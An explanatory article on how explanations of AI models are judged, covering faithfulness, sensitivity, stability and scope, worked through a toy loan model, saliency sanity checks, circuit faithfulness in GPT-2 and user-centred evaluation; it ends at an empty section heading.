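# What makes an explanation of an AI model good: faithfulness, sensitivity, specificity, scope and accuracy, and how they trade off

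## What it means to explain a model, and what can be asked of an explanation

An explanation of an AI model is information about the model that a person can use: scores for its inputs, a rule, a diagram of the computation, or a text. The field that produces and tests such explanations is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. Its researchers have drawn up many lists of the properties a good explanation should have, and these lists have more in common than their wording suggests. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) reviewed the definitions in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found papers using the same word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity.

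A model, for this purpose, is a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and computes an output, such as a yes or a no. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The result is a procedure that works even though nobody has written it down. A person can read the procedure directly from the parameters if there are only three, but large language models have billions, and printing them all would not help anyone understand the procedure.

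One reason to want an explanation is to catch a model that is right for the wrong reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It scored 94% on messages held back from training. But when they explained one of its predictions, they found that it relied on words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The accuracy score didn't reveal the problem because the test messages had the same quirk.

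*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a worse case from medicine. Researchers used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to build a model of the risk of death, and the model learned that asthma lowers the risk, when it actually raises it. The hospitals in the data had treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that fewer of them died. A hospital using the model to decide whom to admit first would have given those patients low priority. The researchers noticed the error only because they had chosen a kind of model whose parts a person can inspect one by one.

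The law can also require an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that such a customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Giving the customer the algorithm does not meet this requirement, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result might. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's wording, contains a related right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems.

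### The main kinds of explanation

A very simple model is its own best explanation, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Any other model has to be explained with a simpler approximation, which leaves something out.

The most common stand-in is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the scores form a heat map. For a text, the features are words, and the scores are shown as highlights. A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the one under study, either on all inputs or only near one. If-then rules can also serve as surrogates, and some models are themselves just lists of rules.

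Other researchers try to work out the network's internal mechanism, meaning what each part computes and where it sends the result. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, which people then try to name. Finally, an explanation can be a text. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) covers highlights, explanations in ordinary language, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps on the way to its answer. Natural language autoencoders, the subject of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), turn a model's internal activity into a written description.

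SHAP, a commonly used method from Lundberg and Lee, scores each feature by its Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.

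*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients. This method moves the input in a straight line from a reference point to the actual case and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. A feature's score is that total multiplied by the distance the feature moved.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, randomly alters the case being explained, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a small surrogate model to the results, weighting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The surrogate is usually a linear model with only a few terms, and its weights are the explanation.

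### A loan model small enough to check

The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* points out that explanations are hard to evaluate because real data contain no ground truth for them. A toy model avoids this problem because we know its rule. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has no past default (failure to repay) and has a steady job, savings or both. The model also receives the brand of the applicant's phone but doesn't use it.

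The model approves a loan, an output of 1, for an applicant with a job, savings and no past default. To say how much each fact contributed, we need a reference input to compare the applicant with, called the baseline. Here the baseline is a person with no job, no savings, a past default and a different brand of phone, for whom the model outputs 0. This leaves a difference of 1 to divide among the features.

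Start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. At some point the output jumps from 0 to 1, and the feature that made it jump takes the credit. Which one that is depends on the order, so the calculation runs through all the orders:

| Order of switching | Feature that turns the output to 1 |
|---|---|
| no default, job, savings | job |
| no default, savings, job | savings |
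| job, no default, savings | no default |
| job, savings, no default | no default |
| savings, no default, job | no default |
| savings, job, no default | no default |

"No default" is credited with the change in four of the six orders, so its Shapley score is 2/3. Job and savings get 1/6 each. Including the phone brand gives 24 orders, and the brand never changes the output in any of them, so it scores 0. The scores add up to 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 0 = 1, which is the whole change.

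The general formula does the same averaging without listing every order. For a feature i among n features,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every set of other features and f(S) is the output with just the features in S switched to the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For "no default", leaving out the phone, the sets that count are job alone (1/6), savings alone (1/6) and both together (1/3), which again makes 2/3.

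The job scores only 1/6 because this applicant also has savings, and either one can substitute for the other. For an applicant without savings, the job decides the outcome.

The scores also depend on the baseline as much as on the applicant. If the baseline is someone with a clean record but no job or savings, the score for "no default" drops to 0, while job and savings rise to 1/2 each. SHAP compares the applicant with an average instead of a single person. If all eight combinations of default, job and savings are equally common, the average output is 3/8, and the scores become 11/24 for the clean record and 1/12 each for job and savings. These three scores add up to 5/8, the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average. All three sets of scores are correct, but each compares the applicant with a different baseline.

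Integrated Gradients needs a smooth function, and a set of yes-or-no switches isn't one. But the formula d × (j + s − j × s), where d, j and s are 1 for "no default", "job" and "savings", agrees with the loan model in every case. Applied to that formula, the method gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the Shapley calculation. This match is a coincidence, because the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, using baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire change to the first number, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally, and they concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

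### What one can ask for

Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. As an explanation of the loan model, the rule "approve anyone with no past default" is fairly faithful. It matches the model on seven of the eight combinations and fails only for the applicant with a clean record but neither job nor savings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* follows earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Researchers have many other tests, which do not always give the same result.

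Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. "The applicant is in work and has money put aside" sounds like a bank manager's reason for lending, but it omits the clean record, without which the model would have refused the loan. Subhash and colleagues make a good argument that plausibility is not a proper standard at all, because when an explanation looks absurd, either the explanation or the model is wrong. If the bank's model really did favour one brand of phone, a true explanation would sound ridiculous, and the bank would badly need to know about it.

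Predictive accuracy is how well a model predicts the world, so it is a property of the model and not of the explanation. If people with savings but no job mostly fail to repay, the loan model is wrong about them, and a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would describe a bad rule.

An explanation is relevant if it tells a given audience something they need for their purpose. An applicant whom the model rejected for having neither a job nor savings needs to know that getting either would be enough. The successful applicant's Shapley scores don't show this. An inspector looking for hidden discrimination may care only about the phone brand's score of 0.

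Sensitivity is the share of relevant factors that an explanation includes, and specificity is the share of irrelevant factors that it leaves out. In the loan model, three inputs matter and one does not. Suppose an analyst changes the applicant's details one at a time and lists whatever flips the decision. Removing either the job or the savings changes nothing, because the other remains. Only changing the default flips the decision, so the analyst's list has a sensitivity of 1/3 and a specificity of 1. An explanation that lists all four inputs has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

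Which of these errors is worse depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying how proteins interact. The applicant will act on the list, so every item on it needs to be real. The scientist can rule out false leads but will never follow up one that the explanation left out.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the model is retrained. If the applicant has a different phone, the Shapley scores stay the same. If the applicant has no savings, the loan is still approved, but the clean record and the job now score 1/2 each, so the job's score has tripled even though the decision hasn't changed. It is debatable whether that is a defect or an accurate report. For inputs that vary smoothly, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) measures stability by how much the explanation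 changes per unit of change in the input.

If the bank retrained its model, the new one might make nearly the same decisions but rely on phone brand instead of savings, because the two are correlated in the bank's data. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* uses "consistency" only for agreement between explanations of different models, and warns that it isn't always desirable. Two models that reach similar answers in different ways should have different explanations.

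Complexity is how much a person must take in to use an explanation. Mental effort is what ultimately matters, but researchers usually measure complexity by counting parts. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, suggest using the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The short loan rule, "no past default", has one condition. The full rule has three, and the two extra conditions let it correctly handle the eighth case, which the short rule gets wrong.

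The last distinction is scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, or the model's behaviour near one input, while a global explanation covers its behaviour over all inputs. The Shapley scores above are local and the full rule is global. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the reverse. For example, having a job matters to the model as a whole, but this applicant would still get the loan without one.

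### The several meanings of "sensitivity"

In the original papers, "sensitivity" has meanings other than the one above, and a high value is good under some of them and bad under others.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines sensitivity as the change in an explanation under small perturbations of the input. Max-sensitivity is the largest value of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x, where Φ(x) is the explanation at input x. Lower sensitivity is better, up to a point. Yeh and colleagues observe that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score but is worthless.

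Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" as the name of an axiom, which a method either satisfies or violates. Their Sensitivity(a) says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. One popular method, which uses the gradient, violates this axiom. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to a feature, and it can be zero at the input even when changing that feature from its baseline value changed the output. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output has risen by 1, but the gradient at the input is zero, so x gets no credit. A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), is a requirement for specificity despite its name, because it says that any feature the function does not depend on must get a score of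 zero.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses "sensitivity" to mean how much an explanation changes when the model's parameters change. High sensitivity is good in this sense, because an explanation of the model ought to change a good deal when random numbers replace the trained parameters. The paper also uses the word for how strongly the model's output reacts to each input.

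Subhash and colleagues list another use of the term, "sensitivity-n", which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output from resetting those n features to the baseline. The loan scores pass when n covers all the features but fail when n is 1, because savings has a score of 1/6 even though resetting it alone doesn't change the output.

The remaining sense of sensitivity is the hit rate, as in medical testing, where a test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects. From here on, "sensitivity" means only this. Change under small perturbations is treated as part of stability, and response to the model's parameters as one test of faithfulness.

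### Where error enters

Murdoch and colleagues combine most of these properties in a framework with three parts: predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy. Descriptive accuracy is another name for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation method captures the relationships that the model has learned. Relevancy is relevance as defined above, and it depends on the audience. They note that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different explanation of a model of genetic data, all of them consistent with one another.

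The scheme is useful because it separates two sources of error. The model can learn a poor approximation of the facts, and the explanation method can misdescribe what the model learned. In the pneumonia case, the curves described the model accurately, and the error was in what the model had learned about asthma.

A model's errors and its explanation's errors can add up or cancel out. Suppose the loan model is wrong about repayment for 10 applicants in 100, and a simple rule offered as its explanation disagrees with the model on 12 in 100. The rule could then be wrong about repayment for as many as 22 applicants, if the errors fall on different people, or as few as 2, if they mostly coincide. In the second case the rule would predict repayment well but misdescribe the model, so its accuracy about borrowers is not evidence that it is faithful.

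An odd-looking explanation may come from an odd model or from a bad explanation method, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found that no empirical test they could think of separated the two causes.

Explaining a finished model doesn't change its predictive accuracy, so it can affect only descriptive accuracy and relevancy. A simpler model is easier to describe but may predict less well on complicated data. Murdoch and colleagues say the right balance depends on the purpose. For an audit of a model's fairness, descriptive accuracy may matter more. They add that average accuracy is too coarse a measure, since a model can do well overall and badly on one group.

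Some researchers put faithfulness first, others judge an explanation by how useful it is to its user, and others would rather build models simple enough to understand directly. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation can be both short and faithful, whether it should stay much the same when little has changed, and how often explanations miss what matters or flag what does not. They also disagree about whether explanations of single cases show how the whole model works, and whether explanations in words report what the model computes.

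## The view that faithfulness to the model comes first

The case for putting faithfulness first is that an explanation is a claim about a model, so it can be true or false. For example, "The bank refused you because you have no job" is either true of the bank's model or it isn't. If it is false, making it shorter or more stable doesn't help. Making it more convincing does harm, because people will act on it, whereas with no explanation they would at least know that they don't understand the model.

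Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation lists earlier convictions when the model relied on the defendant's postcode, the judge would have no reason to object. They conclude that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Such explanations are also easy to make, because a second network trained on human-written explanations will produce text that sounds right whether or not it describes the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that such explanations can hide a model's failures as well as create unjustified confidence.

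A user study can show that an explanation helps people without showing that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

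Subhash and colleagues reject both plausibility and convincingness as standards for an explanation. In their view, an explanation should inform people about the model, which is a different task from persuading them that its decision is right.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation or a human-made answer key. Anyone who could tell by judging an explanation whether it is true of the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An answer key shows what a sensible person would rely on, but a faulty model may rely on something else. That leaves experiments, in which researchers change the input or the model and check whether the explanation still fits.

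### Removing features and keeping them

The simplest experiments delete words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets and proposed two measures for explanations that list the important words. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer on input x, and let r be the listed words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

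Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that drove the answer should weaken it. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the listed words alone should produce nearly the same answer. When an explanation scores every word instead of listing a few, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

For the loan model, "removing" a feature means resetting it to the baseline applicant, who has a past default, no job and no savings. Suppose the explanation for an applicant who also has savings is "no past default, and a job". If we reset both listed features, the model refuses the loan, so comprehensiveness is 1. If we keep only those two, the model approves it, so sufficiency is 0. Both scores are perfect, but the list leaves out savings, which matter as much as the job. Adding the phone brand to the list changes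 neither score, so an explanation can score perfectly on both measures while leaving out a feature the model uses and including one it doesn't.

Researchers disagree about which error comprehensiveness detects. DeYoung and colleagues intend it to show whether the explanation includes all the features the model needed, while Subhash and colleagues classify it as a check for features that don't belong. For this applicant, it detects neither missing features nor ones that don't belong.

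Redundancy causes the problem. Resetting the job or the savings alone changes nothing, but resetting both reverses the decision. An applicant who trusted one-at-a-time tests and gave up both would lose the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg report that such tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently, though they don't endorse the assumption. Photographs routinely violate it. Yeh and colleagues note that deleting scattered pixels removes very little information because the neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing, so they delete whole squares instead.

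### Comparing scores with effects

Feature scores allow a finer test, because their sizes should match the sizes of the effects. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. Choose a group size, go through the groups S of that many features, and compute

corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x with S reset to the baseline) ).

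The first term is the group's total score, and the second is how much the output changes when the group is reset. In practice there are too many groups to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues sample them at random.

Yeh and colleagues measure the size of the mismatch instead. For a random change I to the input, their infidelity is

INFD = E[ ( I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ],

where Φ is the vector of scores, I · Φ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the rest of the bracket is the change that actually happens. Zero is a perfect result.

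One explanation of the loan approval gives the features their Shapley scores, which are 2/3 for "no default", 1/6 each for job and savings, and 0 for phone brand. Another gives all the credit to "no default". The table shows how both do when we reset one feature at a time, and then when we reset every pair of features.

| Test | Shapley scores | All credit to "no default" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, one feature at a time | 0.96 | 1.00 |
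| Correlation, pairs | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Infidelity, one feature at a time | 0.04 | 0 |
| Infidelity, pairs | 0.11 | 0.17 |

When features are tested one at a time, the cruder explanation does better on both measures, because job and savings are redundant and testing either one alone doesn't reveal its effect. The Shapley scores do better when features are tested in pairs, because one of the pairs is job and savings together. The model, the applicant and the formulas are the same in both cases, so the group size alone determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

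Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that several popular methods each have the lowest possible infidelity under some kind of change to the input. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature, the best explanation is the gradient. If each change sets one feature to zero, the best explanation is occlusion, which scores a feature by what happens when it is blanked out. With a particular weighting of groups of features, it is the Shapley value. So we can conclude little from a low infidelity unless we know which changes the researcher made.

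Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also rank methods differently on trained models. DeYoung and colleagues scored words by LIME, by gradients, and by attention weights, which set how much of each word's information a network passes on. Gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention scored better on sufficiency in five of them, by small margins of at most 0.015. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, randomly chosen words scored better on sufficiency than words chosen by gradients or attention.

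The measures did agree on larger differences. LIME scored best on both measures on six of the seven datasets. On a fact-checking dataset, for example, its comprehensiveness was 0.212, compared with 0.059 for gradients and 0.037 for attention. The same results support the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. On five datasets, attention best matched the words that people had marked, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven.

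### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues changed the model instead of the input, replacing its trained parameters with random numbers. If a heat map stays the same after this change, it cannot have shown what the model had learned.

They tried this on several image classifiers, including the large network Inception v3. In one version they randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next, and so on down to the input. In another they randomised only one layer. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM incorporates it. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test.

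The outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after several groups of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the shape of the image shows through even when the gradients are noise. A researcher comparing the maps by eye could easily miss how much they had changed.

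In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines, and found the two strikingly similar. People had found the maps convincing because they traced the object, but an edge detector does that without using a trained model.

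This became a standard test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that maps change under randomisation if the method leaves the gradient calculation unmodified. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. This is probably because an ordinary photograph has one obvious thing to highlight, so a map of what the network uses looks like a map of the outlines. A failure therefore counts against a method on a particular kind of task, and the method may do better on others. Researchers still run the test on new architectures, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

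### Circuits in language models

The same ideas apply to explanations of a network's internal mechanism. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers believe performs a particular task. It covers the whole task, unlike an attribution graph, which traces a single output.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary". The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words, in seven groups with different functions. They judged it by three criteria. Faithfulness means the circuit does the task as well as the whole model, completeness means it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimality means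 it has no unnecessary parts.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe how to compute faithfulness. Run the model on the original sentence, and then on a corrupted one in which a third name, such as Sally, replaces the second "John", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely answers. Then run the original sentence again, but replace the signal on every connection outside the circuit with the signal from the corrupted run. Measure how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" each time. The score is

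(m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the preference with only the circuit intact, b is the whole model's preference on the original sentence, and b′ is its preference on the corrupted one. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that use 1–2% of these connections and recover at least 85% of the model's performance. They also found that two circuits can each share most of their components with one that researchers already trust, yet differ in how faithful they are. So a circuit, like a set of highlighted words, still needs to be tested on the model even if it resembles an accepted explanation.

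Completeness is harder to test. A circuit is complete if it and the full model keep behaving alike whatever parts of the circuit we remove from both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes the gap as D(C∖K, G∖K), where C is the circuit, G is the whole network, K is any set of parts within the circuit, and D is the distance between the two outputs. Trying every K is impossible in a large network, and trying only a few can mislead. Many researchers therefore remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the model fails at the task, which takes less computation.

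Suppose we treat "no default, job" as a circuit for the loan model. It approves our applicant, so its faithfulness is 1, and neither part is superfluous. Now remove the job from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit refuses the loan, but the full model approves it because of the savings, so the circuit is incomplete. The test that takes less compute doesn't detect this, because removing both parts from the full model makes it refuse, just as it would if the circuit contained everything that matters.

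Chen and colleagues explain why this happens so often by describing three ways that components combine, which they call gates. An AND gate joins components that work only together, as the clean record does with an income or savings. An OR gate joins alternatives, like the job and the savings, and an ADDER gate sums the contributions of its components. They prove that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness keeps every connection in the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. A researcher who wants a small, faithful circuit therefore has a reason to leave out the other alternatives. In GPT-2 small, they found that OR gates typically join several backup paths for the same function.

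Their remedy is to run the experiment in both directions, breaking parts of a working run to reveal the AND gates and repairing parts of a broken run to reveal the OR gates. If we start from an applicant with a clean record but no job or savings, adding either one gets the loan approved, so the experiment reveals both.

The score also depends on what replaces the removed parts. The replacement can be zero, an average, random noise or the value from another input. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning that a component may never output zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can break the network even if the component was unimportant. The replacement value is one of six choices that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists for any such experiment. Others include the size of the parts, the word positions to alter, and whether to break a working run or restore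 a broken one. No two of the earlier studies it compares make all the same choices.

In the loan model, the choice of replacement values can change a circuit's score from the worst to the best. Suppose the circuit contains only the job. If the other features get the values of someone with a past default, the model refuses the loan and the circuit scores 0. If they get the values of someone with a clean record and no savings, the model approves the loan and the circuit scores 1.

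Shared benchmarks make results comparable by fixing these choices. *MIB* (2025) provides public leaderboards and a private test set for methods that find circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the competition that followed, in which the organisers scored each entry by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuit sizes, so that no single size decided the ranking. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked especially well.

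A fixed procedure can't guarantee that a circuit holds for more than the sentences used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this on GPT-2 with variants of the same name-completion task, using circuits with 5% of the connections. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Another, found on three-person sentences, scored −0.85 on sentences of that kind. The highest score in this set of results was 0.42. On Hanna and colleagues' scale, a negative score would mean that the circuit does worse than the corrupted run. These small circuits explain the task poorly even by the measure researchers designed for circuits.

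### Training a model on its explanations

If a good explanation shows a model relying on the right evidence, training the model to have good explanations might improve it. This approach is called explanation-guided learning. Its classic form adds a penalty to the training objective when the heat map highlights areas outside the region that people marked as relevant. The risk is that training will change the heat map without changing the evidence the model relies on.

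Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with images in which they controlled every clue. They placed items of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that often indicated the correct label. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, it matched the label 95% of the time. They tested the trained models on images where the shortcut was random, so that a model relying on it would do badly.

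One form of guidance penalised heat maps that strayed from the clothing or failed to match its outline. It made the explanations look much better, raising the share of the heat map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Another form changed the training images instead, for instance by masking everything except the clothing. That raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the models rely more on the clothing, while plausibility improved only modestly. Anyone choosing between the two by looking at heat maps would have picked the one that improved accuracy less.

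Faithfulness didn't rise and fall with either of the other measures. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by altering pixels in order of their scores and checking whether the high-scoring ones affected the output most. When the background matched the label 95% of the time, training on masked images made a convolutional network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods they tried.

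A faithful explanation can describe a bad model, so this is not paradoxical. If an unguided network relies on the coloured square, a heat map that highlights the square can be a very faithful explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in one case guidance moved the heat map towards the clothing more than it moved the model, so the explanation looked better but matched the model less well. Their images are artificial, and a shortcut in a medical scan may be harder to separate from the real evidence. They found the same overall pattern with a transformer, a different kind of network.

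### If every metric is a proxy

Nobody has a record of a network's true reasoning to check an explanation against, so every measure above instead tests something an experiment can settle, such as whether the output changes when certain words are removed. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests rest on three assumptions: that the parts are independent, that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, and that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them. Each can fail. For example, one programmer could write the loan rule as a formula and another as a table of all the cases, and the two programs would make identical decisions by different steps. Since nobody can measure faithfulness directly, a critic may fairly ask what this view puts first.

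The best reply is that one clear failure in an experiment can refute an explanation, even though proving it would require checking every input. Suppose someone says that our applicant got the loan because of the phone's brand. Changing the brand never changes the decision, whatever the other features are, so the statement is false regardless of what "true reasoning" means. Guided Backpropagation's maps failed in much the same way on Inception v3. They survived the loss of everything the network had learned, so they are not a guide to what it had learned.

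Refuting an explanation is too easy. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so the two will disagree on some input, and a determined critic will find it. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" for this reason, and they ask researchers to report how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and for which inputs. For example, a bank clerk could safely use the short loan rule, "approve anyone with no past default", for every applicant who has a job or savings.

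The critic is right that when faithfulness is a matter of degree, the choice of metric matters. In the loan example, two explanations can swap ranks when the tester switches from single features to pairs, so a narrow lead on one metric is weak evidence. A wide lead across several kinds of intervention is much better evidence, and so is an outright failure on an intervention that suits the task.

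## The view that an explanation must serve its user

People want explanations to help them do something, such as appeal a refusal or decide whether to follow a model's advice. On this view, an explanation is a tool, and we find out how good it is by watching people use it.

Faithfulness matters mainly because people act on explanations. A false account of a defendant's risk score is dangerous because a judge will act on it. But faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation good. A printout of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful but useless to almost everyone.

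Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They add that many systems, such as machines that sort letters by postal code, need no explanation, because people have tested them long enough to trust them or because a mistake does little harm. People need an explanation when a system's builders could not write down everything they wanted from it. One of their examples is a clinical system built to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. An accuracy score wouldn't reveal the omission, because it measures success at the incomplete goal, but a doctor who saw how the system chooses treatments might notice it.

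Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to test an explanation. The most direct is to give it to users doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and see whether they do better. Researchers should also check how much an explanation written by a human colleague would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, so a second option is to give lay people a simplified task. For example, they might be given an explanation and an input and asked to predict the model's output, or to say what would need to change for the output to be different. The third option uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, and involves no people. They think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation being tested.

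Comprehensiveness, infidelity and the other faithfulness scores are formulas of this kind. Subhash and colleagues, who catalogue dozens of them, agree that the final measure of an explanation is how well it helps a user do a task. They see the formulas as a way to pick out promising methods before paying for a study with people.

### True explanations that fail their users

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call an explanation actionable if it helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They point out that an explanation can follow a model's decision process faithfully and still be too technical for its users, or fail to help with what they are trying to do. The loan model from earlier, which approves anyone with a clean record and either a job or savings, shows several ways this can happen.

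Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant who has a job and savings, because of a past default. Knowing this reason lets the applicant check that the bank's records are right and stop wasting time on further applications. But it doesn't help them get a loan, because they can't undo the default. If the model counted only defaults from the last six years, telling the applicant when theirs will stop counting would be just as true and much more useful.

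An explanation can also be too long. If a bigger bank's model used thirty yes-or-no facts, a table with its decision for every combination would be completely faithful but have over a billion rows. In explanations of a more reasonable length, how the detail is presented matters. In the study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who could open the details step by step took in much more than people who got a summary, and reported about the same mental effort. People who got all the detail at once were overloaded. Users found the summaries comfortable, but that doesn't show they contained enough detail.

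Some explanations are short but use terms the user can't understand. Suppose the bank compresses each applicant's records into a few dozen numbered columns before the model sees them. "Column 17 was too low" could be exactly right and might help the bank's engineers, but it would mean nothing to the applicant. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to people without technical training. They suggest having a language model translate these explanations into ordinary language and then checking the translation, because it may omit or invent causes.

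An explanation can also mislead by answering a different question from the one the user has. Suppose the approved applicant with a clean record, a job and savings wants to know whether they could leave the job and still get the loan. The job's Shapley score is 1/6, so they might reasonably conclude that leaving would hurt their chances a little. In fact it would change nothing, because they have savings. The score is correct as an average, but the applicant asked about one change. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes the general danger that users infer false things the explanation never stated.

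Finally, a true explanation can make people trust a model that is wrong. Suppose people with savings but no job mostly fail to repay. A loan officer reads that the model approved such a person because of a clean record and savings. The explanation is true of the model and the reasons sound prudent, so the officer signs. If the screen had shown only the model's decision, the officer might have looked at the file.

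### Understanding the model

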